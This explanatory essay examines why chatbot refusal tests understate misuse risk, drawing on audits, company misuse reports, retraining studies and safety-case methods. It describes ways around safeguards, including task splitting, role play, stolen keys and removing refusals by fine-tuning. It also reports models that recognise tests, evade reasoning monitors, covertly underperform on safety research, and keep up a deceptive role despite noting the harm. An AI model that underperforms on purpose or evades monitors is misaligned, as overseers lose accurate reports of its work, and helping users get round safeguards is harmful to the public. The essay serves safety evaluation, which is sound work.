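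OpenAI's count doesn't show whether the three bad answers contained the dangerous parts of the plan, so nobody can tell from it which of these happened. OpenAI was also judging its own product, using the policy in force at the time of the review. Even if its grading was perfect, the success rate per answer was the wrong measure for this threat. That rate was 0.9%, but the investigators had one goal and achieved it, so the success rate per goal was 100%.

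A stricter grader wouldn't solve this problem for an intended-use test, because the test never produces the later answers. To measure the outcome, a grader would have to read the whole conversation and judge what the user could do by the end, which is slow and expensive. The GAO audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026 and covered only four tests, one for each chatbot.

The companies also monitored accounts, but they acted too late. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the undercover account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though the investigators couldn't tell whether that was a safeguard or an error. A suspension might have stopped a longer project, but the investigators already had their plans.

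### The companies' replies

In their published replies, none of the four companies denied that the safeguards can fail. Anthropic said in its letter that it couldn't verify the findings, but Mascaro reports that it did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Intended-use tests don't include this kind of deception.

Google replied that the investigators had tested earlier models and that it continues to improve them. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains. SpaceXAI said it works to improve safety with each release. All four companies told the investigators that they had improved their models or safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News.

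The point about older models is fair, because companies replace their models every few months and a report released in November can't show how well November's products resist the same approach. But a newer model isn't necessarily harder to misuse, as FAR.AI found when it compared two versions of Grok. The companies could settle the question by letting the investigators repeat the tests on current models. They can also look for the weaknesses themselves, because the investigators shared their detailed findings with any company that asked.

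### When ordinary conversation is enough

A few months earlier, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the broadcaster CNN had run a simpler test. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as teenagers and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios about planning violence. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses.

Whether this counts as an intended-use test depends on how the supposed teenagers behaved. Giving a false age doesn't bypass a safeguard. If anything, a chatbot should be more careful when the user appears to be a child. A planned scenario is less natural than a real chat, and researchers may steer it towards the answers they expect. But a troubled teenager could plausibly have the same conversation without knowing anything about jailbreaks, so the test is much closer to ordinary use than to an attack by someone who studies each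 refusal and adapts.

The result shows that a test close to ordinary use can expose serious failures. These failures matter because some people who would never try to get around a refusal may still be dangerous. ABC News reports that authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings.

The CCDH and CNN result may differ from that of the GAO tests, in which the published prompts failed, because the two tests covered different sets of chatbots and took place months apart. The form of the questions may also matter. A prompt from a published collection is often a request for something plainly forbidden, while a person in conversation may reveal a violent intention and, several messages later, ask for ordinary facts one at a time. To refuse, the chatbot has to connect those facts with the intention, and a test with one prompt and one answer, such as AILuminate, doesn't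 measure whether it can.

This suggests that testers could improve their tests with little extra effort by replacing single questions with realistic conversations of ten or twenty messages. They could still use the ordinary product setting and avoid all tricks.

### How people misuse chatbots in practice

The best public records of deliberate misuse come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons development.

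In one case, an Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to build spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The operator also split projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless, and spread later work over smaller sessions. Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" against this approach, but gives no refusal rate for it.

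An intended-use test would have predicted the nine refusals fairly well, but not the other responses. Even the open requests could have worked for the operator, since at that rate ten independent tries have a 65% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

The table sets this case beside five others from the same source.

| Case | How the people involved presented the work | What the safeguards did |
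|---|---|---|
| Spyware aimed at Iranians | Some openly malicious requests, and others divided into harmless-looking tasks | Refused nine in ten open requests, with less consistent results on the divided work |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Hid the goal and the product, and split the work over many sessions | Blocked many requests but not all |
| Purchasing for Russian defence customers | Asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers | Each request looked routine, which made the activity hard to identify |
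| Dating apps with fake users | Gave Claude instructions that read like ordinary role play | Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange that Anthropic sampled |
| Research on making a virus more dangerous | Described the work in an application for scientific funding | A biology filter blocked the requests |
| Redesign of toxins | Presented the work as largely medical, and asked for vague descriptions in progress reports | Mostly let the work continue, by design |

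The last two cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. These cases belong in the table because the company had to judge the purpose of the work from similar evidence.

Misuse also takes forms other than plain requests, and plain requests aren't the main form in these cases. In all four weapons-development operations that the company describes, the people involved split their work across many sessions to conceal what they were building. But the company doesn't publish what share of all misusers ask plainly, hide their purpose or divide the task. Many combine these methods, including the Iranian operator, who used at least two.

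Anthropic treats open malice as a sign of low sophistication, because people who show it are committing their dangerous acts "in plain sight". More capable malicious users exploit the fact that the same biological or technical knowledge has good and bad uses. The underlying problem, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), is that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. Refusal training helps when malice is visible in the prompt, as it is in most prompts in intended-use tests.

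Some misusers also search for weaknesses much as professional testers do. An AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's abilities sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's private reasoning. The vast majority failed, but this did not stop the laboratory from using the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Although the laboratory was not seeking weapons advice, its procedure resembles FAR.AI's random search.

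### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Splitting a task is the hardest of these methods for an intended-use test to detect. A jailbreak includes at least one message that contains a forbidden request in disguise, whereas a well-split task includes none. The model can answer every question correctly, and a careful human grader would approve each answer.

The dating-app case shows that a single exchange may reveal little about misuse. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users over two weeks. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the way the operator made money from it was visible in any single exchange. In a few sampled cases, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

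Like Anthropic, OpenAI has reported task splitting. In its October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, the company described Russian-speaking criminals who asked ChatGPT directly for malicious software. When ChatGPT refused, they asked instead for pieces of code that had legitimate uses and could be put together afterwards.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the danger under controlled conditions in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. Their tests, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, use dangerous questions that leading models consistently refuse and that weaker open-weight models can't answer by themselves. Splitting these questions into parts was an effective way to get help with them. The researchers also identified stateful defences, which track a user's requests over time instead of judging each one alone, as a promising countermeasure.

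Tracking works only if the company can connect the requests, and organised misusers make that difficult. Anthropic describes a political hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so the hacker's activity blended in with the key owners' activity. Other groups rotated through thousands of fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virus research, the operator of the service that had supplied them returned within days.

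People can also split a project between different companies' models. That same operator added a fallback that sent requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them, and tested that it worked. The dating-app studio used one company's model for conversation and others for pictures and short replies. In such cases no single company sees the whole project, so even perfect monitoring at one of them would miss part of it.

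A refusal can still reduce harm by pushing people towards weaker tools. In one case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they gave limited, mainly clerical help. Testing only the newest model would have missed this activity, because the older ones were also available and had weaker safeguards.

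### Are most misusers too unskilled to matter?

Defenders of plain refusal tests might argue that most people who want to misuse a chatbot have little skill, so they ask directly and give up when it refuses. On this view, a model that refuses plain requests stops most misuse, and an intended-use test measures what matters most.

Part of this is probably right. Openly malicious requests do occur, and Claude refused most of those from the Iranian operator. Three quarters of the participants on Gray Swan's tracker never broke a model despite trying. Someone acting on impulse may not come back after a refusal. Splitting a task also requires some knowledge of its parts. The weapons developers in Anthropic's cases already had expertise in the hardware they were working on, and a complete beginner might not know which harmless questions to ask.

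Unskilled users may not give up when a model refuses, because some ways around a refusal take persistence more than expertise. GAO's overview lists role play and gradual steering among the known methods, and anyone who can hold a conversation can attempt them. The investigators in the covert tests succeeded with common techniques while posing as people who knew little about AI.

A person can also lack skill in the harmful task but still be able to use a chatbot. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread cyberattack in February 2026. The attacker got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. The incident shows that low skill doesn't rule out real damage. The report doesn't include how the attacker worded the requests, so it can't show whether plain refusals would have been enough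 to stop the attack.

Unskilled people can also use tools and services that skilled people have built. Anthropic found resellers that offered access to its models through disguised accounts, and notes that anyone can download hacking tools that automate much of an attack. One capable person can build a service that gets around refusals, and its customers can then ask plainly for what they want. The share of misusers who could find a jailbreak on their own is therefore a poor guide to the share who can use one.

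The argument is also based on the number of people stopped, when it should be based on the amount of harm prevented. Suppose 1,000 people want harmful help from a chatbot that refuses every plain request. 900 give up at once, and the other 100 keep trying until half of them succeed. The refusals have stopped 95% of the misusers, but 50 still get help. The chatbot has the same perfect score on plain requests whether these people all want to write scam messages, in which case the safeguard has done a great deal of good, or want to kill large numbers of people, in which case 50 is far too many.

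Plain refusals are therefore worth having, and a developer should fix a model that lacks them before working on subtler problems. Refusals can also help a company find people it would otherwise miss, as when the blocked funding application led Anthropic to investigate and discover a covert service used by dozens of life-science researchers. But the argument supports relying on an intended-use test only when each harm is small and most people stop at the first refusal.

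### The cases nobody detects

Published cases can't reveal how common each kind of misuse is, because two kinds of selection shape them, and they pull in opposite directions.

Clumsy misusers are more likely to be caught. A filter can easily flag an openly malicious request, but a task skilfully split into parts may never attract attention. The company didn't retain the content of conversations on the virologists' service, for instance. Records of what a company caught will therefore overrepresent openly malicious requests.

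Published accounts of misuse favour sophisticated cases. Anthropic says the cases it describes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. This selection makes hidden purposes and divided tasks look more common than they are among the people the company detects. Nobody outside the company can work out which bias is larger.

Developers have no records of misuse when people download a model and run it on their own computers. If a commercial chatbot refuses someone's request and they switch to a downloaded model, the company's figures may count the refusal as a success.

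For the same reason, a lack of cases is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the operations it describes, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Better safeguards may explain this, and the bird-flu case supports that explanation. But misusers may also have preferred cheaper models, or hidden their use of the stronger ones more successfully.

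The records are also weak evidence about how much damage the chatbots caused. The group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. They clearly thought the model was useful, but the company could see only part of their programme. It is unknown how far they would have got without AI.

A company could estimate the missing shares by having people review the whole history of each account in a random sample, then publishing how many misusers asked plainly, lied about their purpose or divided the work. Anthropic did something similar on a narrow scale when it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But real misuse is probably so rare that a random sample would have to be very large, and reading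 that many private conversations would seriously intrude on users who had done nothing wrong.

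## Tests with other access, without safeguards, and with models that notice

People who misuse a model choose where to use it as well as what to type. Intended-use testers choose one setting in advance, usually an app or a developer interface with its normal safeguards on. A misuser can switch to a product with fewer safeguards, or download a model and remove its safeguards. The test result is therefore evidence about misuse only if the tested setting is at least as easy to misuse as any other the person could use.

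### One model in several products

A deployment configuration is a way of offering a model, together with its safeguards. Someone who uses a model through an API can write their own system prompt and may face fewer filters than in the developer's app. Developers also offer different configurations to different groups of customers. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had limited the newest version of its Mythos model to vetted companies and offered everyone else Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails. A refusal rate measured on Fable 5 therefore includes the effect of guardrails that the vetted companies' version may lack.

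A dispute in autumn 2026 about AI answers to election questions depended on this kind of difference. An American nonprofit commissioned a study of how seven AI products answer voters' questions, and described it in Innovating for the Public Good (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers analysed 151,872 answers. They took their prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which makes the study an unusually realistic test of ordinary use. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

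NPR covered the study in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary of that report, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of their work through an API. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable.

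Both statements may be true, since some safeguards could have been off without affecting these answers. But the comparison was internal and concerned ordinary questions about voting. A chatbot's accuracy about a registration deadline probably depends heavily on whether it looks the deadline up. In Anthropic's tests with more than 600 election prompts, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Whether a chatbot refuses to help with a bomb depends on refusal training and filters. Similar election answers in the app and the API are therefore no evidence of similar protection against misuse.

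Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve replies to people who ask whom or what to vote for. A change like that improves the website without altering the model, so a tester who used the API might miss it.

Meta had raised a similar objection two years earlier. In the Las Vegas Sun in 2024, researchers wrote that they had tested several models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers to voters' questions as inaccurate. A Meta spokesperson replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. Few voters use developer interfaces, so this objection is reasonable when the concern is accidental harm. It is a poor objection to tests for misuse, because people who want to misuse a model can use whichever interface refuses least.

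Averages across products are misleading for the same reason. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of dangerous requests in an app, 0.5% through an API and 30% in a downloadable version. If nearly all use is in the app, the average will be close to 0.1%, but a misuser who knows about the downloadable version can get harmful answers to 30% of dangerous requests. Testers should therefore report the safeguards for each configuration separately.

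Even customers of the same product may face different safeguards. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can move. It applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from them. This makes sense as a safeguard but could distort a test, because a tester who sends hundreds of dangerous questions from one account looks much like a misuser. If the company flags the account, the tester will record more refusals than a new customer would get. Testers could detect this by repeating some early questions at the end of the run or by asking the developer which boundary applied.

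### Open weights and retraining

Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the safeguards outside the model, including added defences like those that Bayoumi and colleagues tested. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, so that it stops refusing. If they do, the refusal rate that the developer measured before release no longer applies to the model they are using.

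OpenAI studied this problem before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note that developers had usually estimated the harm from such releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. They call this useful but see "one key flaw" in testing only the released version.

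They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. Playing this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing. This brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

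| Test | Released version | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | 0%, because it refused | Above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline | Still below it |
| Hacking challenges at professional level | Never refused | Slightly better, within the margin of error |
| Simulated networks, without hints | 0%, although it never refused | 0% |

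The refusal score in the first row does not measure what a determined user could get from the model. The released model was perfectly safe on those questions by the standard of an intended-use test, yet the retrained version did better than human experts. Retraining changed little in the last two rows because the model's failures came from a lack of skill, not from refusals.

The retrained model scored below o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's services, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it led by one point. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

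OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

This is far better evidence about misuse than a refusal rate, because the testers did much of what a well-funded misuser would do. It is still not a true worst case: Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. The testers also worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, though they published enough detail for outsiders to criticise the method.

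If a new model adds little to what people can already do with other open models, releasing it adds little risk. But every developer can make that argument, and a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still end with a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds to that of existing open models.

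Open models have improved a lot since then. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported on a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published a month earlier. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as a leading closed model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and says the new results suggest the gap has broadly held. It also points out that users can remove the safeguards from a published model and that the developer can't recall it.

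The conclusion about gpt-oss therefore can't be carried over to the open models of late 2026. Each new model needs its own worst-case study, and the developer has to do it before release, because the decision to release can't be reversed afterwards.

### Unable or unwilling

A model can fail to give harmful help because it won't try or because it doesn't know how. In a simple form:

share of requests that get real help = share the model attempts × share of attempts that succeed

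An intended-use test measures something close to the first factor, how often the model attempts the task. If that is near zero, the result gives no information about the second factor, the model's ability. In the gpt-oss results, the released model attempted almost none of the biological questions, though it had considerable ability to answer them. On the simulated networks, it attempted every task but succeeded at none.

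A jailbreak can make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. It therefore does little damage if the model is incapable of the harmful task, whereas the safety of a highly capable model depends on its safeguards. Testers switch the safeguards off to measure how capable the model is.

AISI did this with three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. The test network, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

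| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every run | – | – |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports these times and costs, along with the institute's many caveats. Several suggest that a real attack would be harder. Nobody was defending the network, one of the built-in Windows protections was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The institute also notes that better software, a larger budget or a human partner might have improved the models' results.

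AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", so the test does not show that an ordinary customer can break into a company for $168. It does show how much hacking ability the safeguards have to block. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest risk level for hacking. That level includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

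The safeguards improved too. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates alone don't show that the newer model is safer. GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into Zero Energy even with its safeguards off, so its weaker refusals would have mattered less for an attack of this kind. Whether the newer model carries more or less risk depends on how often an attacker could keep it working through an entire break-in, which neither test measured. A 15-hour attack gives the safeguards many chances to intervene, but an attacker who is refused can try another jailbreak.

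### When a model fails a capability test

A model's failure on a capability test can mislead in the same way as a clean refusal test, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes the consulting firm's test of the models against a live network, in which only Claude Mythos completed the attack at first. A cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap. Anyone who had concluded from the first result that the other models were harmless would have underestimated what they could do with slightly better software. A misuser with API access or downloaded weights can build a harness too.

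Repeated attempts can also let a model succeed at a task it first failed. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional hacking challenges and estimated that it would solve 75% of them if it had 367 attempts at each. They think someone looking for flaws in a private copy of software could practically make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

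A test can also be so easy that it fails to separate two models. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that average success on simulated network attacks was 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models looked similar on these tasks, but AISI's harder network separated them completely. A developer that wants to rely on a model's inability therefore needs a test that the model clearly fails even with good tools, many attempts and no refusals.

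### Removing the knowledge

Developers can try to make a model less able to help with misuse, instead of less willing. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test.

A refusal test would miss this kind of safeguard, because the model may attempt as many requests as before but do worse at them. Removing knowledge is attractive in principle for open-weight models, since a jailbreak can't restore it. However, much of the ability remained here, since the published model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks.

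OpenAI got a similar result with gpt-oss. The company filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the data from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without that halving. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology.

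Both companies removed only part of the knowledge, so a more thorough removal might still work. But their results show that developers need to measure the remaining ability instead of assuming it is gone. For open weights, developers should also measure it after someone has tried to train the knowledge back in.

### Whether people do better with the model

High scores on a capability test don't necessarily mean a model would help a person cause harm. AISI, for example, did not measure how much the OpenAI models could help a human attacker. An uplift trial measures such help directly. Researchers randomly assign people to use either an AI model or only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare how many in each group complete a task.

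*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a workflow for producing a virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

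The first row compares about four people with five, which is no sign of uplift. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference, in growing cells, fell just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of that likelihood.

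So few people completed the workflow that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have produced a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. It is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

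It is also a useful check on written tests. The retrained gpt-oss, from the same summer, outscored experts on written questions about biological threats, but such questions don't test the manual skill and practice that laboratory work requires. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of that ability carries over to the laboratory.

The result of an uplift trial also depends on whether the safeguards are on. With them on, the trial measures the product as sold, and participants get no help with requests the model refuses. With them off, it measures the help that the safeguards have to prevent. Finding no uplift with the safeguards on would be reassuring about people who give up when refused, but not about someone who knows a jailbreak. Researchers would have to run the trial both ways, or teach one group to get around refusals, to distinguish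 these two cases.

### When a model recognises a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. That assumption has become less reliable because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the company's safety tests, records more signs that the model detected it was being tested (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

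These findings come from tests of the model's own conduct, such as whether it acts improperly when nobody seems to be watching. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. If a model recognises more tests, some of an improvement like that could be limited to tests.

A model that recognizes a test might refuse plain requests more often because it expects someone to grade its refusals, or it might help more readily because it concludes that the scenario is artificial and nobody will get hurt. OpenAI's findings don't provide direct evidence of either effect, because they don't compare refusals of plain requests that a model took for a test with refusals of those it took for real.

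Recognizing a test probably has little effect on how a model responds to the most blatant requests. Leading models already refuse nearly all of them, so recognition could hardly raise the refusal rate. A blunt test request for a weapon also looks much like one from a real misuser. If a model can't distinguish the two, it will treat them alike, and the test result will hold for misusers who ask bluntly, even if the model treats every such request as a possible test.

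The effect could be larger when a test looks different from real use. A model may have seen a public set of test prompts during training, or may recognise the uniform style of prompts that contractors wrote in bulk. Kaur found that test prompts resemble one another more than they resemble real queries, which suggests that such clues exist. In the covert GAO tests, published prompts failed on all four chatbots and improvised conversation then succeeded. The chatbots may have recognised the published prompts, but in conversation the investigators also had more attempts and could respond to what the chatbots wrote, which is enough to explain the difference.

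The problem is more serious for capability tests, because a model could do badly on purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on matched coding tasks when the instructions presented the work as safety research than when they presented it as research on making models more capable. The model did not openly refuse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference, which was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Although this was not a case of recognising a test, a model that can quietly do worse at work it objects to might do the same when testers ask it to plan an attack. The testers would then mistake unwillingness for inability. This problem affects only low scores. The successes on Zero Energy prove that those models have the ability, whether or not they knew they were being tested.

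Researchers could measure the effect on plain requests by sending the same dangerous requests in two settings, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like an ordinary conversation, and comparing the refusal rates. They would need about 2,300 requests in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 99% to 98%. They would also have to keep the requests equally clear in both settings, because a conversation can change how harmful a question seems as well as whether it looks like a test.

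## How safety cases, standards and laws combine the evidence

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have refusal rates, jailbreak results, capability scores and records of earlier misuse. None of these is an estimate of harm, so somebody has to combine them into a judgement. A safety case does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

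The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard and describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. If it can, the developer needs a case based on mitigations and must argue that safeguards keep the help from people who would misuse it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's Zero Energy network could form part of an inability case for that kind of break-in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, so a safety case for either model has to rely on safeguards.

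### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a procedure for the second kind of argument. The AI Security Institute summarises it in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. A usage policy forbids users to launch cyberattacks with the model, but a safeguard requirement is that they must not be able to.
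2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

Intended-use tests belong in the third step. The institute lists "static evaluations of safeguard behaviour on existing datasets" as one type of evidence, alongside red teaming and automated attacks. It also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or review the developer's.

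The five steps don't set a threshold for how much evidence is enough, so a developer could follow them all and still be unable to tell whether seven hours of expert work to find a jailbreak is reassuring or alarming. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this problem and points to a worked example that converts such measurements into an estimate of risk.

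### A safety case built on attackers' time

That example comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It concerns a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer offers the model only through its own servers and wants to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold.

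The imagined attacker is a novice acting alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The central idea is that safeguards slow attackers down, and that many will give up before they have worked long enough to succeed.

To measure how much effort it takes to evade a model's safeguards, experts first write a set of harmful requests that cover the steps toward a particular harm. A red team then tries to get answers from the protected model. Its members may reword a request, split it into parts or combine pieces of several answers. A grader scores each result from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The results are used to plot a curve for each red-teamer, relating time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

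The team testing the safeguards consists of members of the public who earn bounties and contractors hired for their skill at breaking safeguards. The contractors get bonuses when they succeed and own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

Because account bans would interrupt the red team's work, the developer only tells the team when it would have banned an account, and adds the time a real user would need to get a new one. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

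**Converting effort into harm.** Clymer and colleagues estimate annual risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Experts supply a, D and f. They also estimate p for a world without the assistant and, using capability tests, for a world in which the assistant has no safeguards.

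The red team's results provide the third version of p, for the assistant with its safeguards on:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many of them a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all r. In words, attackers make the same progress as before but need E(r) more days to do it. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The formula printed for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one, which the definitions show to be a slip.)

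The developer releases the model only if the uplift is below the threshold. The red team keeps testing after release and can search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker would. If the estimated uplift is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how the method works. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, most of them short, and each day of useful work with the protected assistant requires two more days of evading safeguards. Three months of effort then produces only one month of progress, and 12 months produces four.

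| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance of success, assistant without safeguards | Chance of success, assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 1.9 | 0.45 |

If each success causes $10 million of damage, the assistant adds $17.7 million of expected damage per year without safeguards and $3.2 million with them. With a threshold of $5 million, the developer could release only the version with safeguards.

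An intended-use score would enter this calculation through E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards. If the model answers a plain request, the evasion time for that request is zero. A bad score therefore shows that the safeguards add little delay, while a perfect score shows only that the delay is more than zero.

Suppose two assistants refuse every plain request. Each day of useful work requires two days of evading the safeguards on the first assistant and ten minutes on the second. Their intended-use scores are identical, but the uplift is $3.2 million for the first and close to $17.7 million for the second. Only people who try to evade the safeguards can measure that difference. The score also doesn't measure the number of attackers, their patience, the damage or the model's underlying ability.

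The score would still be useful for routine checks. The developer Clymer and colleagues describe retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, so it can't repeat months of red-teaming after each update. It could instead quickly run a fixed set of plain harmful requests to check that the model still refuses them, and a matching set of harmless requests to check that it doesn't refuse too much.

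### Premises that may fail

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters." They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

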